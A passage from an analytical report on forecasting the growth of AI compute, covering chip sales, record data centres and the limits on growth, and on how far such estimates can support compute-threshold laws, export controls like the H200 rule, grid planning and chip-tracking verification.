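| Designers included | Growth per year since spring 2022 | Growth per year since January 2024 |
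|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Nvidia and Google only | 3.6-fold | 2.9-fold |

The January data would therefore have given a rate close to October's if the fit had started in 2024. Most of the revision comes from leaving out the 2023 surge, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, and much less comes from new evidence about 2026.

The second row matters because the dataset has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024. The three companies account for one-fourth of capacity in the first quarter they are included, so growth looks faster in any fit that spans the change. Epoch AI considers the effect on its growth rate minimal. In this check, the change in coverage explains about 0.3 of the 3.9 and also makes the later slowdown look larger than it was.

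Incomplete quarters can have a similar effect. The January dataset covered only the first weeks of the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google. Including that quarter as if it were complete lowers the longer fit from 3.9 to 3.4, close to the published 3.3. Epoch AI may have included the quarter this way, or used a slightly different edition of the data.

The October rate of 2.5 lies outside January's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. January's calculation could still be correct, because the interval covers uncertainty about the average slope and assumes a constant rate over the whole period. It doesn't allow for a change in the rate, which is what a forecaster most needs to know about.

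New chip generations often change the growth rate of sales. In the January dataset, quarterly sales grew by 47% between the first and third quarters of 2024, doubled over the next two quarters as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, and grew by 43% over the two quarters after that. Continued for a full year, these rates would multiply quarterly sales by about 2.2, 4 and 2, respectively.

Part of each jump in capacity comes from chips that deliver more performance per dollar. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, but most of the gain came with Blackwell. If capacity grows 2.5-fold and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. In a year without a better generation of chips, the same growth in spending would increase capacity only about 1.7-fold.

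This makes the latest data hard to interpret. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

Some published growth rates also describe a stock instead of a flow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. An older Epoch AI estimate is that the total capacity of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. These figures can all be correct, but a forecaster can't use them interchangeably.

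### How far ahead each kind of evidence reaches

Forecasts for the next few quarters can draw on production that has already begun. If wafers are used about 12 weeks before the chips are sold, as Epoch AI assumes, factories are already working on next quarter's deliveries. Suppliers also publish revenue forecasts. Broadcom forecasts $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its fourth fiscal quarter of 2026, 30% above the third-quarter figure. Nearly all packaging capacity was in use in 2025, which limits how many more chips designers can sell until new packaging lines open.

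Construction provides evidence about roughly the next two years. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. To estimate when a site starts operating, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first power, and uses a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. A finished roof is therefore good evidence about the next five months. Cleared land is weaker evidence about a longer period, and permits for later buildings can extend forecasts to 2028.

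Even complete data on the largest projects would account for only a small part of a world forecast. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) add up to 9.1 gigawatts of IT power by 2028. At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's New Mexico site, they would hold about 27 million H100e. The world stock would pass 300 million H100e by the end of 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025.

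Announcements cover far more capacity but are much weaker evidence of what companies will finish. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* reports that the US project pipeline grew from 93 to 241 gigawatts during 2025, with only a third of it under active development. That year, capacity under construction in North America's main data-centre markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts, according to CBRE figures cited in Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). These markets may not include remote AI campuses such as Abilene, but the contrast shows that a growing pipeline is a poor guide to construction.

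In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. It therefore concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. This figure leaves out power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average, the share would be 37.5%. For a pipeline of 241 gigawatts, 25% is about 60 gigawatts and 37.5% is about 90.

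Forecasts beyond 2028 rely almost entirely on extrapolation. In its May 2026 study of inference, Epoch AI extrapolated growth of 3.4-fold a year to 2032. Over six years, that rate multiplies capacity by about 1,500, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by about 240. Today's chip counts can't show which rate will be closer to actual growth.

### Record data centres

The size of the largest data centre is a popular measure of the pace of construction, but its growth rate depends on whether size means computing capacity or power. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September it found that the record for IT power had grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months.

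If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power grows 2.3-fold, capacity per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold a year. Comparing two sites gives a similar result. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e and 139 megawatts of IT power in September 2024, or about 720 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,160, which implies growth of 1.3-fold a year. A forecast that assumed electricity demand grows as fast as computing capacity would therefore be too high, and the error would grow every year.

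Different sites can also hold the records for computing capacity and power. When Colossus 1 had the most computing capacity in the world, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the most power, at 237 megawatts, but computing capacity equivalent to only 80,000 H100 chips.

Both trends rest on very few data points. The power trend has six, two of which mark expansions of Amazon's New Carlisle site when it was already the largest. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, estimated growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year for power and from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold for compute.

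Epoch AI's projections for the two records also differ. It expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expects the record to return to the trend. It expects the power record to stay near the trend until early 2027, but the three record sites due in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Fitting a separate line to the projected sites gives growth of 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months.

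Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. One reason for caution is that its database includes a planned site only after construction has started. Builders can finish a large site in under two years, so construction may not yet have begun on the site that will be the largest in late 2028.

Better chips could also keep compute on trend while power falls behind. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have 4.6 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 with only 1.85 times the power. This implies about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, 2.5 times as many as at Colossus 2. Most of the projected increase therefore depends on chips that nobody has installed yet, and the construction site provides no evidence about them.

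### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of completion dates are the easiest to check. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five US sites to pass one gigawatt by July 2026, but two of them apparently still hadn't by November 2026. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but it had 1.1 million by November. The forecasts in the next table date from June 2026 and covered only the next few months.

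| Site | Forecast in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by 1 July | Reached in mid-June |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e by 21 June | Expected in October, reached by early November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million H100e by 1 November | About 1.02 million in early November |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million H100e by 1 October | Not among the five largest sites by power in November |

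Two of the four forecasts were accurate, and New Carlisle was about four months late. Prometheus is harder to score because it was not among the five largest sites listed in November, although the 760,000 H100e that Epoch AI listed it as already having in June should have put it there. A change in the database may explain its absence better than a construction delay.

These scores also share a weakness because Epoch AI made both the forecasts and the later estimates, mostly with the same methods. If its cooling model overstates a site's power, the forecast and the later estimate will both be too high, and the forecast will look correct.

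Delays matter more when the industry grows quickly. Epoch AI expects 80% of its operating dates for record sites to be within three months of the true date, and allows a six-month margin for other sites. If the record grows 3.3-fold a year, the trend rises 1.8-fold in six months. A site planned as the world's largest could therefore be well below the record if it opens six months late, with no change in its design.

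Spending forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. In 2025, IEEE ComSoc reported a forecast that the five hyperscalers' capex would exceed $600 billion in 2026. By October 2026, four of them (all but Oracle) planned to spend $720–740 billion, at least 20% more. Some of the increase pays for more expensive memory, so the forecast may have underestimated compute by less than it underestimated spending.

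Forecasts of chip shipments have a mixed record. Morgan Stanley's Trainium2 forecast, based on packaging capacity, was close, while Intel probably missed its own target for Gaudi 3. A few cases can't establish a general error rate, but they suggest that reserved factory capacity is better evidence than a seller's target.

### What could slow growth?

Analysts disagree about whether electricity, memory, chip production or money will limit growth first. Electricity has received the most attention. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that US AI power capacity will rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. Capacity would have to grow only 1.6-fold a year over five years to reach that level. The sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them in the United States,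 already had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in late November 2026, so construction appears to be ahead of the forecast.

Under the same forecast, a single training run will need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps growing 2.3-fold a year from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, one site could supply that much in mid-2028. At the slower rate of 1.5-fold, it would take until early 2030. The forecast could therefore come true even with the slowdown in Epoch AI's projections, provided that a developer wanted to use a whole site of that size for one run.

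Memory may be a tighter limit. Spencer and Singh cite a ceiling of about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which would be roughly 35 million H100e a year with Blackwell chips. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, designers sold about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 33 million in 2026, just below the limit, and 83 million in 2027. To stay on that trend in 2027, the industry would need either chips with 2.4 times Blackwell's computing capacity per watt or much more memory than these analysts expect.

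Money could run short at about the same time. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the four largest spenders' planned spending for 2026 would buy about 12.6 gigawatts of servers if 75% of it goes to AI. If their spending rose by another 84%, as it did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, they could buy about 23 gigawatts in 2027. That is close to the memory limit, without counting other buyers. They would have to spend more than $1.3 trillion that year, so whether memory or money limits growth first depends on how much investors will lend.

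In June, Epoch AI reported that five hyperscalers' cash capex was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But in August it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The findings are compatible, because a company that spends more than it earns can still borrow or bring in partners. Growth then depends on lenders' confidence, which chip and construction data don't measure.

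Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason for growth to slow that doesn't depend on any resource running out. Investors will probably fund a thousandfold increase in compute in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the results of each step before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, compared with 2.2-fold if it takes three.

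The argument is plausible, but the construction data don't yet confirm it. Companies can begin the next site before the last one has opened, as OpenAI and its partners have done with Stargate. This shortens the time between steps, but it also means companies commit the money before they have seen the results.

### From compute to capability

Forecasts of AI capabilities, such as those of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, depend on more than the number of chips. A forecaster also has to estimate how much of the world's compute one developer will have, how much of that will go into a model, how quickly methods will improve, and how well the resulting model will do useful work.

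OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute can change quickly. Its compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates continued for three years, OpenAI's compute would grow 64-fold and its share of running chips would rise from about 11% to 26%. If its share stayed constant, its compute would grow only 27-fold. Epoch AI's world total can't show which is more likely, because that depends on OpenAI's revenue and contracts.

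Total compute is also a weak guide to the size of the largest training run. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, twice as fast as the recent growth in chip sales. That can continue for some time, because Grok 4's training was equivalent to only about 12 hours of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If the largest run doubled every year relative to the world's capacity, it would be equivalent to 16 days of that capacity after five years. A developer would reach the limits of its own fleet much sooner, or could decide, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, that a smaller run gives better value.

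Algorithmic progress adds far more uncertainty to forecasts than hardware does. The revision from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold annual growth lowers a three-year forecast of new capacity by a factor of 2.3. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 216,000-fold over three years. Few people would expect the highest rate to last that long, but even a much narrower range would add more uncertainty than chips do.

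Chip data can rule out some scenarios for the next year or two, such as one that needs more chips in 2027 than the available memory and packaging allow. They do little to help estimate when AI could perform a particular job, because that depends mainly on algorithmic progress and the extent to which higher test scores lead to useful work.

The same applies to forecasts of a shortage. In May 2026 Epoch AI said a "compute crunch" was probably near if trends continued, because demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. It put demand at 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second and estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell racks could supply 0.5 to 20 billion. For the same number of chips, the shortage would already have begun if supply were at the low end and demand at the high end, but would be about four years away if the reverse were true.

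## How far can the data support laws and other government decisions?

A forecast can be off by a factor of two and still be useful, but a law has to put each model, chip or customer on one side of a line. How much error is tolerable depends on where that line is and the consequences of a mistake. The tolerances in this table are rough judgements.

| Decision | What officials need to know | Error they can tolerate | Error in public estimates |
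|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | Training compute | Tenfold or more for the largest models | Threefold to 31-fold |
| Licensing H200 exports to China | Whether any US order would be delayed | Almost none | Only industry totals exist |
| Planning a grid connection | Peak power of one site | Perhaps 10–20% | Usually up to 1.4-fold |
| Sizing a public computing centre | Prices and researchers' demand | About twofold in the world total | Probably well under twofold |
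| Enforcing a limit on training runs | Number of hidden chips | Under 0.2% of the world's stock | At least several per cent |

### Training-compute thresholds

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
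| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

Under the EU, California and New York laws, developers calculate the compute themselves. The EU's two-week period starts when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. California and New York apply their strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish the compute figure, although the Commission can ask to see it.

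Outsiders can therefore only estimate who is covered. The next table uses the ranges that Epoch AI attaches to its labels to show how high an estimate must be for its entire 90% range to lie above each threshold.

| Label of the estimate | Needed to clear 10²⁵ | Needed to clear 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (within a factor of 3) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely (within a factor of 10) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
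| Speculative (within a factor of 31) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the EU threshold under any of the labels, but it would exceed the American one only as a "Confident" estimate. All the estimates for GPT-4.5 exceed the EU threshold, but some are above the American one and others are below it. For a model close to a threshold, such as Apertus 70B, a wrong guess about utilisation is enough to change which side of it the model falls on.

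A developer could probably cross either threshold without outsiders noticing. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10²⁵ operations take 7 million H100-hours, or 3,250 H100s running for 90 days. With servers and networking, they would draw less than 5 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need 32,500 H100s and about 46 megawatts. Epoch AI's database misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Hardware data are even less useful for a company with a million chips, because it always has enough for such a run, whether or not it does one. Benchmark scores help only once the model is public. An employee or a cloud provider is more likely than satellite imagery to reveal that a developer has crossed a threshold.

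An outside estimate can still give the Commission a reason to request a developer's records, which the EU Act allows it to do. The Commission can also itself designate a model as a systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel. If the estimate only prompts a records request, an error of a factor of three doesn't matter much, because the Commission can get the actual figure from the developer's records.

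The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can identify early the few models that deserve a regulator's attention. A developer knows the planned size of a model and its training data before the run starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, out of the thousands released. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what regulators care about, but they come later and cost more, so regulators can use a threshold to decide which developers have to run them.

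Critics object that capability depends less and less on the operations the laws count. Reinforcement learning is a problem mainly for outsiders estimating compute, because California's definition includes it explicitly and the EU's covers methods that improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data. Inference is a real gap, because a model that reasons for longer can do harder tasks without any change in its training compute.

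Gains in algorithmic efficiency are the most serious problem for a fixed compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model as good as one trained with 10²⁶ operations will need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is below the threshold in the American laws. Legislators partly anticipated this. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, and California's technology department has to recommend updates every year. But efficiency gains would justify lowering the threshold, while the growing number of large models creates pressure to raise it. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter but inadequate as the only test, especially for models that companies copy from larger ones.

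### Has a rule reduced China's compute?

To show that an export control worked, an analyst needs to know how much compute China had before and after the rule, and to estimate how much it would have had without the rule. Public data give the before and after figures with wide margins of error, and cannot provide the estimate without the rule.

Counting exports of Nvidia's H200 as chips in use would greatly overstate China's compute. The United States allowed licensed sales to China from January 2026, but CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. That is a third of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk had estimated were inside China in spring.

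Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips in November. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that equals about 89,000 H200s. The Hong Kong stockpile would have cost $16 billion, so most of it must have been sold in earlier quarters or not yet be counted as sold.

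Beijing's decisions also obscured the effect of an earlier US rule. Epoch AI notes that China restricted H20 imports itself after the United States lifted its block on the chip in July 2025. A fall in legal imports after July is therefore weak evidence of what US policy did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

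The uncertainty about smuggling is as large as the effects that officials want to measure. The 90% interval for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 spans 1.3 million H100e. If a rule kept out several hundred thousand legal chips, officials could not tell from the data whether smugglers had replaced them all.

Prices give some evidence of scarcity. CNA reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, and about four times the licensed price. Buyers evidently could not get as many chips as they wanted, but the price doesn't show whether the US government, the Chinese government or growing demand caused the shortage.

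Some conclusions hold even if the estimates behind them are far off. For example, a government doesn't need a precise count of Huawei's chips to decide whether Huawei can soon replace Nvidia. In one analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, and found that Huawei's computing capacity would still be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The analysis describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000. The conclusion still holds, because Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were only 4.5% of Nvidia's, measured in H100 equivalents.

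The size of the US lead depends much more on assumptions. IFP estimated that, with no chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips run in 8-bit or 4-bit precision. With unrestricted H200 exports, the lead would be between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Exports clearly shrink the lead in that analysis, but a policy that depended on keeping a tenfold lead would need better data.

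### The H200 supply condition

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for exports of the H200 and similar chips. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer for use in the United States, and that factories will not divert capacity from "similar node or more advanced" chips for American users. For each chip, the computing capacity exported to China may not exceed half of what has already been shipped to customers in the United States.

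Outsiders can estimate the cap only roughly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's 4.3 million Hopper chips and assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States. The cap is half of that US figure, or roughly 787,500 H200s, and IFP thinks the total could reach one million with AMD's equivalent chip included. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the combined cap at about 890,000. If H200s made up 40% or 60% of Hopper sales, IFP's method would give 645,000 or 968,000. The government does not need these estimates, because the application must state how many chips the company has shipped in the United States.

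It is harder to establish whether exports reduce American supply. IFP separates chips already in stock from chips still to be made, and finds weak evidence of harm from exporting existing stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its recorded Hopper sales had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so customers still wanted to use the chips, and some might have bought them at the price offered to China.

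IFP finds strong evidence that exporting newly made chips takes capacity from American customers. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory makers cannot produce any more, making 100,000 H200s uses the memory needed for 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that the United States then loses 1.7 times as much computing capacity as China gains (1.9 times at Epoch AI's conversion rate). This is an upper limit, since any spare memory would reduce the loss.

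Epoch AI's finding that four designers used over 90% of memory and packaging supply in 2025 supports the claim that little of either was spare. Epoch AI lists the H200 condition as a use for these data, but they end in December 2025, just before the rule took effect. The supply figures are also indirect, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and Epoch AI estimates the size of the memory market from Micron's statements. AI chips' low share of advanced wafers does not show that wafers were plentiful, because phone and computer chips use most of the rest, and the rule protects American buyers of those chips too.

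Even perfect industry totals could not prove compliance, because the rule forbids delaying any American order. Detecting a delay requires order books, delivery times and prices from Nvidia, and production schedules from TSMC and the memory makers. IFP lists questions that officials could ask to get this information. The clearest public evidence also concerns one company's production decisions. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newer Rubin chips for American customers. Public estimates can still justify asking an exporter for proof of compliance.

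### Energy planning and public computing centres

A grid operator needs to know how many megawatts a site will draw and when. This is hard to estimate from chip counts because computing capacity per megawatt varies so much between sites. Cooling equipment gives a better estimate, but Epoch AI's 80% range for a one-gigawatt site is still about 700 megawatts wide. The local utility has more precise figures in the customer's application and, later, its meter readings.

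Public data are more useful for judging whether applications are realistic. An operator can check whether a developer has cleared land, ordered equipment or applied for the same project elsewhere, and give connections first to projects that are under way.

National planners face a larger uncertainty, because the central projections of US data centres' electricity use in 2030 differ by 223 terawatt-hours, or about 25 gigawatts running all year. Building for the lower figure risks shortages, and building for the higher one could leave other customers paying for unused lines. Planners can tolerate this error if they build in stages and make developers pay for the capacity they reserve. They can't wait for better data, because a grid connection often takes longer to build than a data centre.

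Governments that invest in their own computing centres can tolerate more error in the world total. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion buys about 26 megawatts, or 32,000 H100e if the chips are Blackwells. That was 0.16% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and less than 2% of OpenAI's. Even if the world total were off by 20%, the centre would still have far less compute than the largest developers. But it could handle nearly ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same time. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many researchers would use the centre and what renting would cost, and neither can be worked out from counts of the world's chips.

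The centre's share of world compute also depends on the purchase date. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, that share falls by a factor of 16 in three years. A government that wants to keep a certain share has to plan for regular purchases.

### An international limit on AI development

An agreement to limit training runs would need far more accurate data than any of these decisions do. A banned run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or about 8,000 for a year. The first number is 0.16% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and the second is 0.04%. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of that stock, the remaining 200,000 H100e would be enough for six of the 90-day runs at once.

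Public estimates are far less accurate than this. The chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out may account for several per cent of the world's compute, and the uncertainty interval for smuggled chips alone is 40 times as wide as the capacity needed for the 90-day run. More efficient training methods would also reduce the number of chips a violator needs each year.

Random inspections can find small violations, but only among declared chips:

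chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips in violation)ⁿ

If 0.16% of declared chips are used in a banned run and inspectors can recognise the run from any one of them, checking about 1,840 chips gives a 95% chance of finding it. These inspections cannot find undeclared chips. An agreement would therefore depend on a complete initial inventory, and estimates from sales data could show only whether a country's declaration was far too low.

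New chips would be easier to track than old ones. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, according to IFP, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip's serial number before it shipped. They would also need access to Huawei's separate supply chain, and they would still have to find the millions of chips already sold.

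A slowdown in construction would be easier to verify than a ban on a training run. If countries agreed to limit new gigawatt-scale sites, satellites could observe the construction long before the chips started running. One or two smaller hidden sites would break the agreement without defeating its purpose, whereas one hidden site could be enough to defeat a ban on particular models.

### What better records would show

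Governments could obtain much of the missing information by requiring companies to report it. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal status | Would show | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large clusters | No general US duty; partial duties abroad | Size, location, owner | Smaller clusters, purpose |
| Customer identification | US rule in force since 19 November for restricted customers | Tenant and its parent company | Most other tenants |
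| EU data-centre reporting | In force | Electricity use and IT power | Chips, users, purpose |
| Chip-location checks | Bill before Congress | Country of exported chips | Users, chips in the United States |

In October 2023, US President Biden issued an executive order that required reporting of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 100,000 in 16-bit. A cluster of 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and still be below the threshold, so a useful threshold would have to be lower.

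Such reporting would take owners little work, because they already know what they have. Companies have stronger objections about secrecy, because a list of clusters would show competitors how fast a rival is expanding and would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. A government could publish only totals, but it would still have to protect the full list.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Under a new US rule, American companies that want to ship certain chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence must report those shipments every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says each report must give the product, quantity, destination and the parties' parent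 companies. These reports go to the US government, so they would improve public estimates only if it released totals.

Under the same rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s or four to five racks of Blackwells. A tenant using that many chips would draw about one megawatt, far too little to identify from outside, so the data centre must check who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New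 Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. It also covers intermediaries and linked data centres, which makes it harder for a tenant to avoid the rule by splitting its rentals. But it exempts chips used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems. The same chips can train language models, so applying the exemption requires checking how they are used.

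Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to restrict it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the department now claims the ban has existed since 2023. Data centres also have to collect ownership information from customers, some of whom will regard it as private. Suppliers that already serve restricted customers have only 90 days to obtain a licence.

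Even if the rule works, sales data may not show it. The Vanguard USA reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia's Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Chinese companies will lose access to compute while Nvidia's sales stay the same.

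EU reporting has a much lower threshold. Every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power has to report its electricity use, IT power and water use each year, unless it serves only defence or civil protection. Five hundred kilowatts can power about 350 H100s, so the rule covers many sites that satellites would miss. But operators do not report which chips they use or who they run them for, and the EU publishes only aggregate figures to protect trade secrets. Adding the number of AI chips to the form would take little work and make the data far more useful for measuring compute.

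Chip-location checks are closest to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

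A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. They could disconnect the chip, which would show that it was missing but not where it was.

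The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it has since announced that neocloud customers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Infeasibility is therefore now a weak objection. Security is a stronger one, because attackers could exploit a flaw in tracking software that runs on many chips. Nvidia made a similar argument in 2025 against building remote shut-off switches into chips.

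Inspections avoid that risk, but Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March required only "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, recommends random or very short-notice visits. The committee's version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

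Location checks would be most useful against smuggled chips, the part of China's compute that outsiders estimate least accurately. They would not reveal rentals, because a server in Johor rented to a Chinese user is still where its owner said it would be.
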